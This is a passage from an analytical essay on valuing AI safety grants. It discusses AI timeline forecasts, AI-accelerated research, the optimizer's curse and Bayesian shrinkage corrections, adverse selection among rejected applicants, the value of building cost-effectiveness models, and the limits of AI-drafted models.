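The most influential recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

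Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of METR's report. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey with much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050, which implies only about a 40% chance by then.

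| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the rate of progress | Median of 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms leading professionals at most desk work, at a limited cost | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
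| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |

Part of the gap comes from the different definitions. A grant's deadline is the last date its result could still help, and that date could come well before AI can do most desk work cheaply. The panel also answered before METR published its report.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have reacted too strongly to that report, which concerns only AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to master other work. Anthropic may also have run many more experiments, which could explain as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does.

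Recent forecasting errors support the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it most. These errors are a reason to give the panel's dates less weight, although they don't show that the two groups' forecasts for 2050 are wrong.

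Whether the invented grant passes depends on the forecast used. Ord's range implies roughly a 10% chance that the danger arrives within three years, which puts the cost at $18.5 million per basis point. The middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues, 50% before 2028, raises the cost to at least $33 million. A funder that weighted the two forecasts equally would use 30%, and the grant would just pass at $23.8 million. Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial slowdown, so a funder that thinks governments or companies may impose one should lower their percentage before using it.

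### What Coefficient Giving changed

Coefficient Giving cites shorter AI timelines as one reason for making larger grants and deciding faster. In 2025 it set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. According to *Claire Zabel*, Coefficient Giving's profile of the team's leader, the team also launches projects suited to that scenario. The funder's other AI teams work by topic and hedge across different possible arrival dates.

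Coefficient Giving has also changed how it finds projects. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member wrote that as their timelines shortened, they had put more effort into creating new organisations, because nobody had sent good applications to fill many critical gaps. Under short timelines, this makes sense only if a new organisation can produce something useful soon after it starts. Coefficient Giving has not published figures on how long that usually takes.

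Coefficient Giving is also moving quickly because it expects new donations. It argues that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years, since organisations need time to hire and expand. This is Ord's argument for early growth applied to a much shorter period. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking also thinks most of that work is worth doing even under long timelines. If so, a timeline forecast affects which of those grants should come first more than whether they meet the funding bar.

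Ord worries that people already working on AI risk may have gone too far towards short timelines. He thinks the wider world prepares too little for an early arrival, while specialists may neglect projects that take five years or more. He can't see everything they are working on, so this is only a suspicion.

### When AI does the research

AI can also change a grant's inputs before any danger arises. If AI agents do much of the work, a project may cost less and finish sooner, but estimates of the speed-up vary widely. A forecast by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Kokotajlo work, cites a METR study in which AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because of who took part. The same forecast cites an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times. In Coefficient Giving's *How we use AI to speed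 up our work*, a biosecurity researcher reports working 5 to 10 times as fast.

People may overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this answer implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

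Even a large speed-up in research may not shorten the whole project by much. Suppose AI makes the invented grant's research five times as fast, but developers still need two years to adopt the technique. The total wait falls from 36 months to about 26. The chance of being too late drops from 40% to 29%, and the cost per basis point falls from $27.8 million to $23.6 million, which narrowly meets the bar. If AI also halved the project's budget, the cost would fall to $11.8 million. But other teams could use the same AI to find the technique themselves. If that cut the counterfactual share from 30% to 15%, the cost would return to $23.6 million.

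The evidence is weakest for the kind of work that safety grants often fund. Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it may not apply to more complex work. A team can quickly check whether code runs, but not whether a technique would restrain a system more capable than any that exists. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thinks that weaknesses in AI systems' reasoning and alignment have already limited how much the systems help, and could become the main obstacle to automating coding. But he also cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' research judgement on tasks with verifiable answers.

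How far AI can replace human researchers matters most for training grants. Suppose AI makes human researchers unnecessary after six years, even if the danger comes later. The PhD stipend in the table above then yields an average of 0.6 years of useful work instead of 3.6, and the undergraduate course yields none. But if people are still needed because AI handles unclear problems badly, a graduate who directs many AI agents could achieve far more per year than a researcher does now.

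AI research labour could also undermine Cotton-Barratt's argument for working on an early danger. Suppose people do 10,000 person-years of safety research before the danger arrives, and AI systems add the equivalent of another 90,000 in the final year. By his formula, an extra year of human work today is worth a tenth as much as without the AI systems. That work could still be worth a great deal if it changed what those systems worked on, which is Ord's reason for setting a field's direction early.

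### Grants that rank the same at any date

When two grants produce results at the same time, and those results stay useful equally long, AI timelines don't affect which grant is better, because the chance of being too late reduces the value of both by the same proportion. A funder choosing between two one-year technical projects can therefore skip the timeline forecast unless both are close to the funding bar.

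Timelines matter when the projects take different amounts of time. If a slow project would be worth twice as much as a fast one at the same price, it is the better choice when it is more than half as likely as the fast one to finish in time. The ranking also depends on price. The PhD stipend in the table provides at least as much useful work as the undergraduate course at every date, so it is never worse at the same cost per researcher. If the course costs a third as much per researcher, the stipend is still better if the danger arrives in six years, but the course is better if the danger arrives in 12 or 25.

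Fast projects don't always have the advantage either. Ord recommends being less enthusiastic about approaches that depend on the details of today's world, since those details may change before transformative AI arrives. Suppose the short project's technique works fully on the systems of two years from now, half as well on those of six years from now, a tenth as well at 12 years and not at all at 25. Its average usefulness falls from 100% to 52%, below the invented grant's 60%.

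Grants that bring experienced people into the field this year are among the least sensitive to timelines. A researcher who can start at once and work for up to ten years does two years of work if the danger arrives in two years, six if it arrives in six, and ten at the later dates. At the same cost per researcher, this grant is at least as good as the PhD stipend or the undergraduate course at every date in the table. Staff who disagree about timelines can still agree on a grant like this. They need a forecast only when comparing grants whose ranking depends on the date.

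## Why the highest estimates tend to be too high, and how to correct them

A funder that estimates the value of many applications and supports the ones with the highest estimates should expect those grants to be worth less than estimated, even if its staff guess too high no more often than too low. Applications usually reach the top of the list partly because they are good and partly because staff overestimated them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem and proposed a correction.

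### How choosing the best creates the error

The simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero, meaning the expected value that an analyst with unlimited time and money would calculate. A real analyst's estimates have random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between -1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The highest of four averages 1.03, and the highest of ten averages 1.54. For 30 options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an average of around 2.

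Errors in AI grant estimates are easier to describe as ratios. If 90% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true value, the errors have a standard deviation of 1.4 on a natural logarithmic scale. Suppose a funder estimates ten equally good grants with errors of this size. The highest estimate will typically be 1.54 standard deviations too high, which is 2.16 log units, or more than eight times the true value.

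*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option the funder chooses. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. That estimate is right on average, and the chosen option can't be worth more than the truly best one.

The error shrinks when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are -1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. The original paper put this average overestimate at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007 after a reader found a mistake in their simulation.

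Shared errors also reduce the problem. If staff use the same inflated figure for how much risk any successful technique would remove, every estimate is too high by the same proportion and the ranking doesn't change. But if the funder has a fixed bar, more grants will seem to meet it than really do.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions. When all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and the only mistake is to expect too much from it. That mistake doesn't change which grant a funder picks if it has to choose one of ten, but a funder that can also keep its money may approve a grant it should have rejected.

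### Why the least certain options rise to the top

Noisier estimates are more likely to be far too high. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50 coins, which is almost exactly right. The labels on the other nine could each be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest is 60. The box labeled 60 looks best, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins.

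In a 2012 paper, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu found that when early success brings further success, the highest performers may have less expected skill than people who did merely well. In such settings, an extreme result mostly shows that luck had an unusually large effect.

When nobody knows how noisy each estimate is, a higher estimate can imply a lower expected value. *How much do you believe your results* describes 2,000 hypothetical medical trials of treatments whose true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half, but the reader can't tell which trials are which. A treatment that scores 2.5 has an expected quality of about 0.64, while one that scores 4 has an expected quality of only about 0.53, because the higher score is much more likely to come from one of the noisier trials.

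A grantmaker who sees an estimate of 60 microdooms from a $100,000 project should therefore suspect that something went wrong in the model. Staff who know why one estimate is more reliable than another can avoid some of this suspicion by recording the reason.

### A simulated contest between grounded and speculative projects

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a funder choosing between well-tested and speculative projects. Each project's true effect, in lives saved per $1 million, came from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for well-tested projects and 200 for speculative ones. In each of 10,000 runs, the funder compared 15 projects of each type and chose the one with the highest estimate.

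The funder chose a speculative project 93% of the time, and about 70% of its choices between the two leading projects were wrong. It would have saved nearly twice as many lives if it had ignored the speculative projects. The averages below come from the same settings.

| Type | Estimate for the top project of 15 | True effect of that project |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 194 lives | 155 lives |
| Speculative | 388 lives | 78 lives |

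In titotal's simulation, the speculative project with the highest estimate looked twice as good as the top grounded one but did half as much good. titotal then multiplied the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. With this correction, the funder chose a grounded project 90% of the time and was right in 75% of runs.

As titotal points out, these results assume that the true effects of speculative projects vary no more than those of grounded ones. People who make speculative grants usually believe they vary more. If the true effects of speculative projects had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, the right multiplier for them would also be 0.8, and the best of the 15 would save about 620 lives on average. So a funder can't judge a high estimate without knowing how much the true effects of projects of that kind vary.

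### Deriving the correction on a log scale

Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by shrinking it towards a prior, which is what the funder believed about such grants before it saw the estimate. Grant values can differ by large factors, so the calculation is simplest in logarithms.

Let m be the logarithm of the prior median, and τ the standard deviation of true values around it. Let x be the logarithm of the estimate, and s the standard deviation of its error. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true log value θ is proportional to the prior probability of θ times the probability of seeing x if θ is true:

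**exp[−(θ − m)² ÷ 2τ²] × exp[−(x − θ)² ÷ 2s²]**

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve. Its peak is where the pull of the prior, (θ − m) ÷ τ², equals the pull of the estimate, (x − θ) ÷ s². Solving for θ gives:

**corrected log value = m + w × (x − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)**

The funder should move a fraction w, the weight, of the way from the prior to the estimate. The remaining variance is w × s², and the mean is the median times e raised to half that variance.

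Suppose the funder of the invented grant believes the median $100,000 application removes 0.1 microdooms, a rate of $100 million per basis point. With τ = 1.0, 90% of applications are within a factor of about five of that median. The estimate for the grant is 0.6 microdooms, with noise of s = 1.4.

1. The weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.96), or 0.34.
2. The estimate is six times the prior median, and ln 6 is 1.79. Multiplying by 0.34 gives 0.61.
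3. The corrected median is 0.1 × e^0.61, or 0.18 microdooms.
4. The remaining variance is 0.66, so the mean is 0.18 × e^0.33, or about 0.25 microdooms.

The grant now costs about $39 million per basis point instead of $16.7 million, so it no longer meets the $25 million bar. To meet the bar after correction, a grant would need an original estimate of about 2.3 microdooms, or $4.4 million per basis point.

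If these assumptions are right, about 8% of applications truly meet the bar, but 21% have estimates that meet it. Only about a quarter of that 21% truly meet the bar.

Even $39 million may be too low. The 0.6 is an average, already raised by the top of the modeller's range of 1.5 to 150 microdooms, and the noise of 1.4 measures the spread of that same range. Step 4 therefore counts the high values a second time. Starting from the range's median avoids this. The estimate is then 0.225 microdooms, which shrinks to a mean of 0.18, and the cost rises to $55 million per basis point.

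The correction also stops a modeller from making a grant look better by being less certain about it. Widening the range to 0.5–450 microdooms cut the uncorrected cost to about $5 million, but with shrinkage from the median it raises the cost from $55 million to $57 million.

The next table returns to the estimate of 0.6 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower value | Cost per basis point | Higher value | Cost per basis point |
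|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior median | 0.03 microdooms | $87 million | 0.3 microdooms | $19 million |
| Prior spread (τ) | 0.5 | $73 million | 1.5 | $23 million |
| Noise (s) | 0.7 | $25.5 million | 2.0 | $47 million |

Two of the changes reverse the decision, and both are changes to the prior. A funder could easily defend either of them.

### What if a few grants are enormously valuable?

Speculative funders can object that a bell-curve prior, even on a log scale, gives huge successes too little probability, so anyone using it will dismiss an outstanding grant when one appears.

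A heavy-tailed prior gives more probability to extreme values. In a power-law distribution, the chance of exceeding a large value is inversely proportional to that value raised to the power α. Grants ten times as valuable are 100 times as rare if α = 2, but only about 13 times as rare if α = 1.1. The table applies power-law priors, modified to start at zero, to the estimate of 0.6 microdooms, keeping the prior median at 0.1.

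| Prior | Corrected estimate | Cost per basis point | Average application before evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, τ = 1.0 | 0.25 microdooms | $39 million | 0.16 microdooms |
| Power law, α = 2 | 0.37 microdooms | $27 million | 0.24 microdooms |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 0.49 microdooms | $20 million | 1.1 microdooms |

With the heaviest tail, the grant clears the funder's bar. But that tail also implies that the average application costs about $9 million per basis point, so the funder could beat its bar by funding applications at random. A funder that doesn't believe this needs to assume a thinner tail, and with α = 2 the grant just misses the bar.

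The choice of prior matters more for very high estimates. With the lognormal prior, an estimate ten times as high is worth only 2.2 times as much after correction. With a power law, the correction multiplies all estimates far above the median by the same factor, e^(−(α − ½)s²), which is about a nineteenth for α = 2 and just under a third for α = 1.1. An estimate ten times as high therefore remains ten times as high after correction, and a funder looking for rare, outstanding grants can still recognise them.

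Errors can have heavy tails too. A misplaced decimal point or a missing step can make an estimate wrong by a factor of 100, as GiveWell found in a published figure it had relied on. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill and lasting luck, and replaced the worst 10% in each period. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck followed a bell curve. When luck had a heavy tail, the share rose at first and then fell back towards its starting level of 50%, because the firms that survived longest were mostly those with extraordinary luck.

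The objection therefore holds only if true values have a heavier tail than errors do. Venture capital gives some evidence that successes are heavy-tailed, but investors eventually learn what each company is worth. A funder of AI safety research doesn't learn what each grant was worth, so it can't tell whether its highest estimates come from the best grants or from the largest errors.

### Karnofsky's argument for larger corrections

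Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for such corrections in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the second. To account for the number of reviews, a beer-rating site he describes adds ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. A beer with one five-star review then scores 3.78, while a beer with 100 five-star reviews scores 4.88.

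Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post. It is the same weighting as in the derivation above.

Karnofsky thought that people who lower their estimates by a round figure rarely lower them enough, because the figure doesn't depend on how noisy the estimate is or how far it is from the prior. Suppose the funder of the invented grant halves every estimate. An estimate of 0.6 microdooms becomes 0.3, close to the 0.25 that shrinkage gives. But an estimate of 6 becomes 3, while shrinkage with the lognormal prior gives about 0.56.

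His most extreme example is a claim that an action is worth X, measured in standard deviations of the prior, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Someone might assume a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless and still value the action at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X grows. The Bayesian estimate is X ÷ (X² + 1), or just under 1/X. If X is a million, the seemingly cautious discount values the action at 100, while the Bayesian estimate is about a millionth.

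This is a good reply to people who make unlimited claims, but it depends on the error growing as fast as the claim on an ordinary scale. If the error is instead fixed on a log scale, a higher estimate is always worth more, even after adjustment. Toby Ord, replying on the blog, agreed that estimates need adjusting towards a prior but said a normal or lognormal prior was wrong for some of these cases. He also pointed out that the post is an argument against unadjusted estimates, not against choosing the option with the highest expected value.

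Karnofsky didn't think a formula could usually make the adjustment. He believed his intuition drew on far more experience than he could write down, and that a formal prior limited to what he could justify might be less accurate. He admitted that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. He gave more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated arguments, as he did in his later case for cluster thinking. If four modellers independently estimated the invented grant at 0.6 microdooms, their average would have half the noise of a single estimate, and the cost would fall from $39 million to $25.5 million. In practice, they would probably share many assumptions, so averaging their estimates would reduce the noise by less.

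### Dickens's model with a prior built in

In *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (2016), Michael Dickens tried to do what Karnofsky thought impractical. He measured everything against the direct benefits of GiveDirectly's cash transfers and applied a lognormal prior to each estimate, which shrank the more uncertain estimates more.

The prior changed Dickens's ranking. Before the correction, he estimated that AI safety research was about 100 times as good as animal advocacy. Afterwards, he estimated that animal advocacy was twice as good, because his AI safety estimate was much less certain. He found the result intuitively wrong but thought it would be silly to build the model and then ignore it.

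A third option, spreading good values among AI researchers, originally came out far ahead of both. Dickens later found that an arithmetic error had inflated its uncorrected estimate by several orders of magnitude. Without the error, it looked slightly worse than AI safety research. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, because the option with the largest mistake ranked first. The model was designed to prevent this, but its noise setting covered uncertainty about the inputs and not arithmetic errors.

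In *On Priors* (2016), Dickens explains that he chose the prior by deciding he would be indifferent between giving $1 to the Against Malaria Foundation and $6–8 to GiveDirectly, then looking for a spread that gave roughly this answer. He concedes that this begs the question a bit, but thinks it reasonable to set the model using comparisons he understands and apply it to ones he doesn't.

Dickens's example of work on existential risk had an uncorrected estimate of 10^40 times the value of cash transfers. His preferred lognormal prior reduced this to a median of 225, while the thinnest-tailed power law he tried left it at about 10^17. Experience with malaria nets can't show which prior is right, because it has to be extrapolated too far. Dickens rejected the power law partly because he found its result implausible, so his view about existential risk influenced his choice of the prior that was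 supposed to correct the estimate.

The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that a fixed prior can't respond to evidence that it is wrong. He suggested using a weighted mixture of several distributions and updating the weights as evidence arrives. Dickens expected that even a 10% weight on the power law would make very high estimates far more credible.

### GiveWell's sceptical adjustments

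GiveWell discounts individual inputs but doesn't shrink its final estimates to correct for the optimizer's curse. The clearest example is its 87% cut to the measured benefit of deworming. titotal warns that adding a general correction would discount the same lucky trial result twice. The invented grant would also be discounted twice if cautious staff lowered each input and then shrank the total.

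GiveWell also thinks its close scrutiny of programmes already reduces the curse. This is partly right, because further investigation tends to expose overestimates. titotal isn't fully convinced, since the estimates for two equally scrutinised programmes can still differ greatly in uncertainty. GiveWell would then treat them as equally trustworthy, although the less certain one is more likely to be too high. titotal found barely any discussion of the problem by other organisations in effective altruism, and expects it to be worse for causes with less evidence than GiveWell's.

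### Where would the prior come from?

Every correction above depends on how much the true values of grants differ and how large the errors in the estimates are, and nobody has measured either for AI safety grants. Ben-Haim raises the same difficulty with Smith and Winkler's solution in general. Dickens thought that building a proper data set of randomly chosen interventions might take a team of researchers several years, even at an organization like the Gates Foundation. Coverage Critic considers the whole approach a wrong-way reduction because the data are lacking.

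Even in global health, estimates depend on how much charities are assumed to differ in cost-effectiveness. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, considered a programme that appeared to save a life for $100 and assumed it was at the 95th percentile of cost-effectiveness. If the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, the median charity would spend about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of ten, it would spend about $260.

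A funder could estimate part of what it needs from its own files by having two members of staff independently model the same 50 applications. The typical gap between their estimates of the same grant measures the noise, and the remaining variation between grants is an estimate of the true spread. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1.4 log units, the gaps would have a standard deviation of about 2.

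This method misses any error the two modellers share. If both overrate technical research and underrate policy work, their shared bias looks like a real difference in value between those groups of grants. The funder would then overestimate the true spread and correct too little. The funder also can't use this method to learn the prior median, because staff may be too optimistic about every grant.

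A funder can at least set a separate prior for each input. It can start the chance of success from base rates and the counterfactual share from what happened to rejected applicants. Only the prior for the amount of risk removed then depends on a guess. A funder that uses no prior and takes an estimate at face value is in effect assuming either that the estimate has no error or that true values vary without limit.

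### Applicants whom other funders have turned down

Estimates can also be too high because of adverse selection. If a larger or better-informed funder has already funded the best applications, those that remain are worse on average than their written proposals suggest.

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, which Thaler (1988) traces to three oil engineers. When several companies bid for the same drilling rights, the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and to pay too much. The same can happen with grants, because applicants often approach several funders and may need only one approval. If five funders independently estimate the same project with noise of 1.4, the highest estimate is typically about five times too high, and the funder that made it is the most likely to fund the project.

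A modeller can treat another funder's rejection as evidence. Suppose half of the projects like the invented grant have a 30% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, for the usual average of 20%. A funder that knows the field better approves 80% of the stronger projects and 30% of the weaker ones. Only 22% of the projects it rejects are strong, so their average chance of success falls to 14% and the cost rises to $23 million per basis point, barely within the bar. If a second such funder independently rejects the project, the chance falls to 11.5% and the cost rises to $29 million.

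The counterfactual share is held at 30% in these figures, but a rejection also makes it less likely that anyone else will pay. If the share doubles to 60% after the first rejection, the cost falls to $11.5 million. A modeller who raised the share but forgot to lower the chance of success would calculate a cost of $8.3 million. In this example, the rejected project is more cost-effective, because even the weaker projects do some good and no one else will fund them. That would not be true if the other funder had found the project likely to do harm.

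The reason for a rejection therefore matters more than the number of rejections. For example, the extra rejections after the Long-Term Future Fund raised its threshold in August 2023 reflected its budget more than the quality of the applicants. A funder can ask applicants who else has considered the project, then ask those funders whether they lacked the money, thought the project was outside their field, or knew something the application left out.

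## When a model is worth building and how far it should move a decision

Modelling a grant takes time that staff could spend on other applications, so it is worth doing only if the estimate might change what the funder does.

### The value of information

The value of information is the average gain that someone can expect from learning something before they decide. For a grant model, it is:

**value of a model = chance that it changes the decision × average gain when it does**

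Suppose ten hours of modelling cost $1,000 in staff time. A funder is about to approve a $100,000 grant, and there is a 10% chance that the funder will learn from the model that the grant is worth only half as much as one of the same size at the funding bar. The funder would then move the money to a project at the bar, a gain worth $50,000 of funding at the bar. The expected gain from modelling is 10% of that, or $5,000, which is five times the cost of the model.

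For a $33,000 grant, roughly the median at the Long-Term Future Fund, a model with a 5% chance of changing the decision has an expected gain of only $825. Ten hours of modelling would cost more than that, but modelling that took less than about eight hours would be worthwhile.

A funder can estimate the chance that a model will change a decision. The funder in the previous section believed that the median $100,000 application removes 0.1 microdooms, that 90% of applications are within a factor of about five of this, and that 90% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. With a bar of $25 million per basis point, these assumptions determine how often a corrected estimate would reverse a decision and how much the funder would gain. The table keeps the same uncertainty and varies how good the application looks before anyone models it.

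| Expected effect of $100,000 before modelling | Decision without a model | Average gain from modelling | Average gain if the grant is $33,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 microdooms (a typical application) | Reject | $1,000 | $300 |
| 0.4 microdooms (exactly at the bar) | Either | $23,000 | $7,500 |
| 1.2 microdooms (three times the bar) | Approve | $1,100 | $400 |

A $1,000 model roughly breaks even on the typical application and on the very promising one, but returns more than 20 times its cost when an application is so close to the funding bar that the decision could go either way. That return depends on staff being very unsure of the grant's value. If they already knew that 90% of such applications were within about 40% of the bar, modelling would gain only about $1,100, because a wrong decision would do little harm.

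### Hours per grant

Ten hours is a lot for a small fund. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week. The fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of roughly 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, that is 12 hours per grant, but about three and a half for each of the 878 applications it received in the year to March 2023.

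Sempere puts the time for a Long-Term Future Fund grant at about an hour. A group exercise he ran on nine larger AI grants took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, counting everyone's time. GiveWell's average grant is more than 100 times the size of the fund's, and one of the fund's managers guessed that the difference in effort was even larger.

An hour of modelling costs $100 at the rate above. If that hour has a 5% chance of moving money away from a grant worth half as much per dollar as the fund's bar, it is worth spending on any grant over $4,000. A small fund can therefore justify a quick model for most of its grants, but a ten-hour model only for large grants or close decisions.

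### One model for many similar grants

Small grants are often similar, so a funder can spread the cost of one careful model across many of them. Suppose staff spend 50 hours, or $5,000, modelling a typical six-month research stipend and use the result for 100 applications averaging $33,000. The model then costs $50 per application. If it changes just one decision, moving $33,000 from a grant half as valuable per dollar as the funder's bar to one that meets the bar, the gain is worth $16,500, more than three times the model's total cost.

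A class model is also useful when the budget changes. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding bar at the end of 2022. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* reports that, by the fund's own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new bar. A funder with a written estimate for each type of grant could see at once which types a new bar would rule out.

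Staff can't use the class model to tell which of two stipend applicants is better, so they still have to adjust for the person and the project. Any mistake in the model also affects every application they value with it. If staff overestimate how many stipend holders stay in the field, they will overvalue all 100 applications, and they won't find the error by comparing the applications with each other.

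A single grant is worth modeling on its own when it is large or unusual, the decision is close, and staff could learn something about the input that the decision depends on. For small grants of a familiar kind, a funder does better to model the class once and spend a few minutes on how each application differs.

### Do models change or improve decisions?

There is very little public evidence on when a model is worth building or how far it should move a decision. The Oxford Prioritisation Project gave its £10,000 to the organisation with the highest adjusted estimate. Larger funders have not published how often a model reversed a decision about an AI safety grant, and no funder has published a comparison of grants chosen with and without models.

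Such a comparison would need many grants. Suppose a funder randomly chose which applications to model, and modelling raised the share of funded projects that succeed from 20% to 30%. The funder would need nearly 300 funded projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, more than the Long-Term Future Fund supported in two years. Even then, the result would cover only the observable steps.

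Researchers have done the easier test of whether careful people reach similar estimates. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), six researchers each spent one to two hours valuing 15 documents by comparing them in pairs. Their results varied greatly, and so did one person's answers when similar comparisons were worded differently. One researcher's values spanned about five orders of magnitude, and another's spanned more than 12.

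Sempere's exercise on nine grants is closer to a funder's problem. He asked six people who knew something about AI safety to value the grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the field in 2018. In one method, they compared grants in pairs. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of a well-known researcher's work. For many grants, the same person's 90% intervals under the two methods did not overlap.

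The group then talked for an hour and divided about 100 points among the grants, and the new estimates mostly agreed. The agreement may have come from shared information or from social pressure. One participant thought that common sense had shaped the new estimates more than the pairwise comparisons had, since people had just moved points from one grant to another. Sempere suggested having a separate group value the same grants to see whether the agreement extended beyond one group.

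None of this shows whether explicit estimates beat overall judgement, because nobody knows what the nine grants were worth. In the fisheries study, even wrong models outperformed managers, but that study could compare both with a known outcome. The exercise does show that two hours of structured comparison by people with relevant knowledge is not enough to make an estimate reliable.

Sempere also explicitly modelled one of the nine grants, which went to GovAI, an AI governance research group then at Oxford. He assumed a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that Google DeepMind is the builder. He then assumed that GovAI raises the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%.

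Multiplying these figures gives 16 basis points, but he reported 8.1. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he reported 52 basis points, but the ranges he printed average about 5. Using ranges therefore cut the estimate by about two-thirds, although the published results show a sixfold increase.

His conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity probably still holds, because its budget was tiny compared with even the lowest of these values. A tenfold mistake might have changed the decision on a grant closer to the funding bar. One commenter found the model too optimistic and pointed out that it left out GovAI's work in bringing people into the field. Only someone who knows the group could raise that kind of objection, but anyone with a calculator could have found the arithmetic errors.

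### Models drafted by AI

Language models have made expected-value models much faster to draft. *Introducing Squiggle AI* (Gooen, 2025) describes a tool that writes a complete Squiggle model from a plain question, fixes its own code errors and checks for suspicious results. It cut the time Gooen needed to create a model from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. A run cost between $0.10 and $0.35 and usually finished within three minutes.

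Gooen's figures imply that, at $100 an hour, the labour cost of a model fell from about $250 to about $33. At that cost, a model would be worth building for almost any grant if it were just as good. But Gooen had no quantitative measure of quality, partly because nobody knows the right answer to most cost-effectiveness questions.

Gooen warned that the tool tended to be overconfident and leave out important considerations, and that its results often varied widely between runs. One sample model valued the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year. He recommended generating two to four models for each question and treating them as starting points. A funder can see some of the uncertainty by comparing runs, but every run may leave out the same consideration.

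The tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than the models available in December 2026. Newer models probably make fewer coding and arithmetic mistakes. It is harder to know whether their guesses about speculative projects are better, and QURI's *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs* lists the lack of clear benchmarks for such models as a challenge.

QURI's 2025 competition for AI-assisted estimates shows that a mistake can go unnoticed when AI also does the judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each entry three times, and QURI averaged the results. After QURI announced the scores, a participant examined the scoring program and found a calculation error, and correcting it changed the winner.

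The rubric gave 40% of the marks for surprising findings and 20% for robustness. That suits a contest meant to produce interesting ideas, but a funder using the same rubric would favour models with large errors, because mistakes are one of the most common reasons for surprising results.

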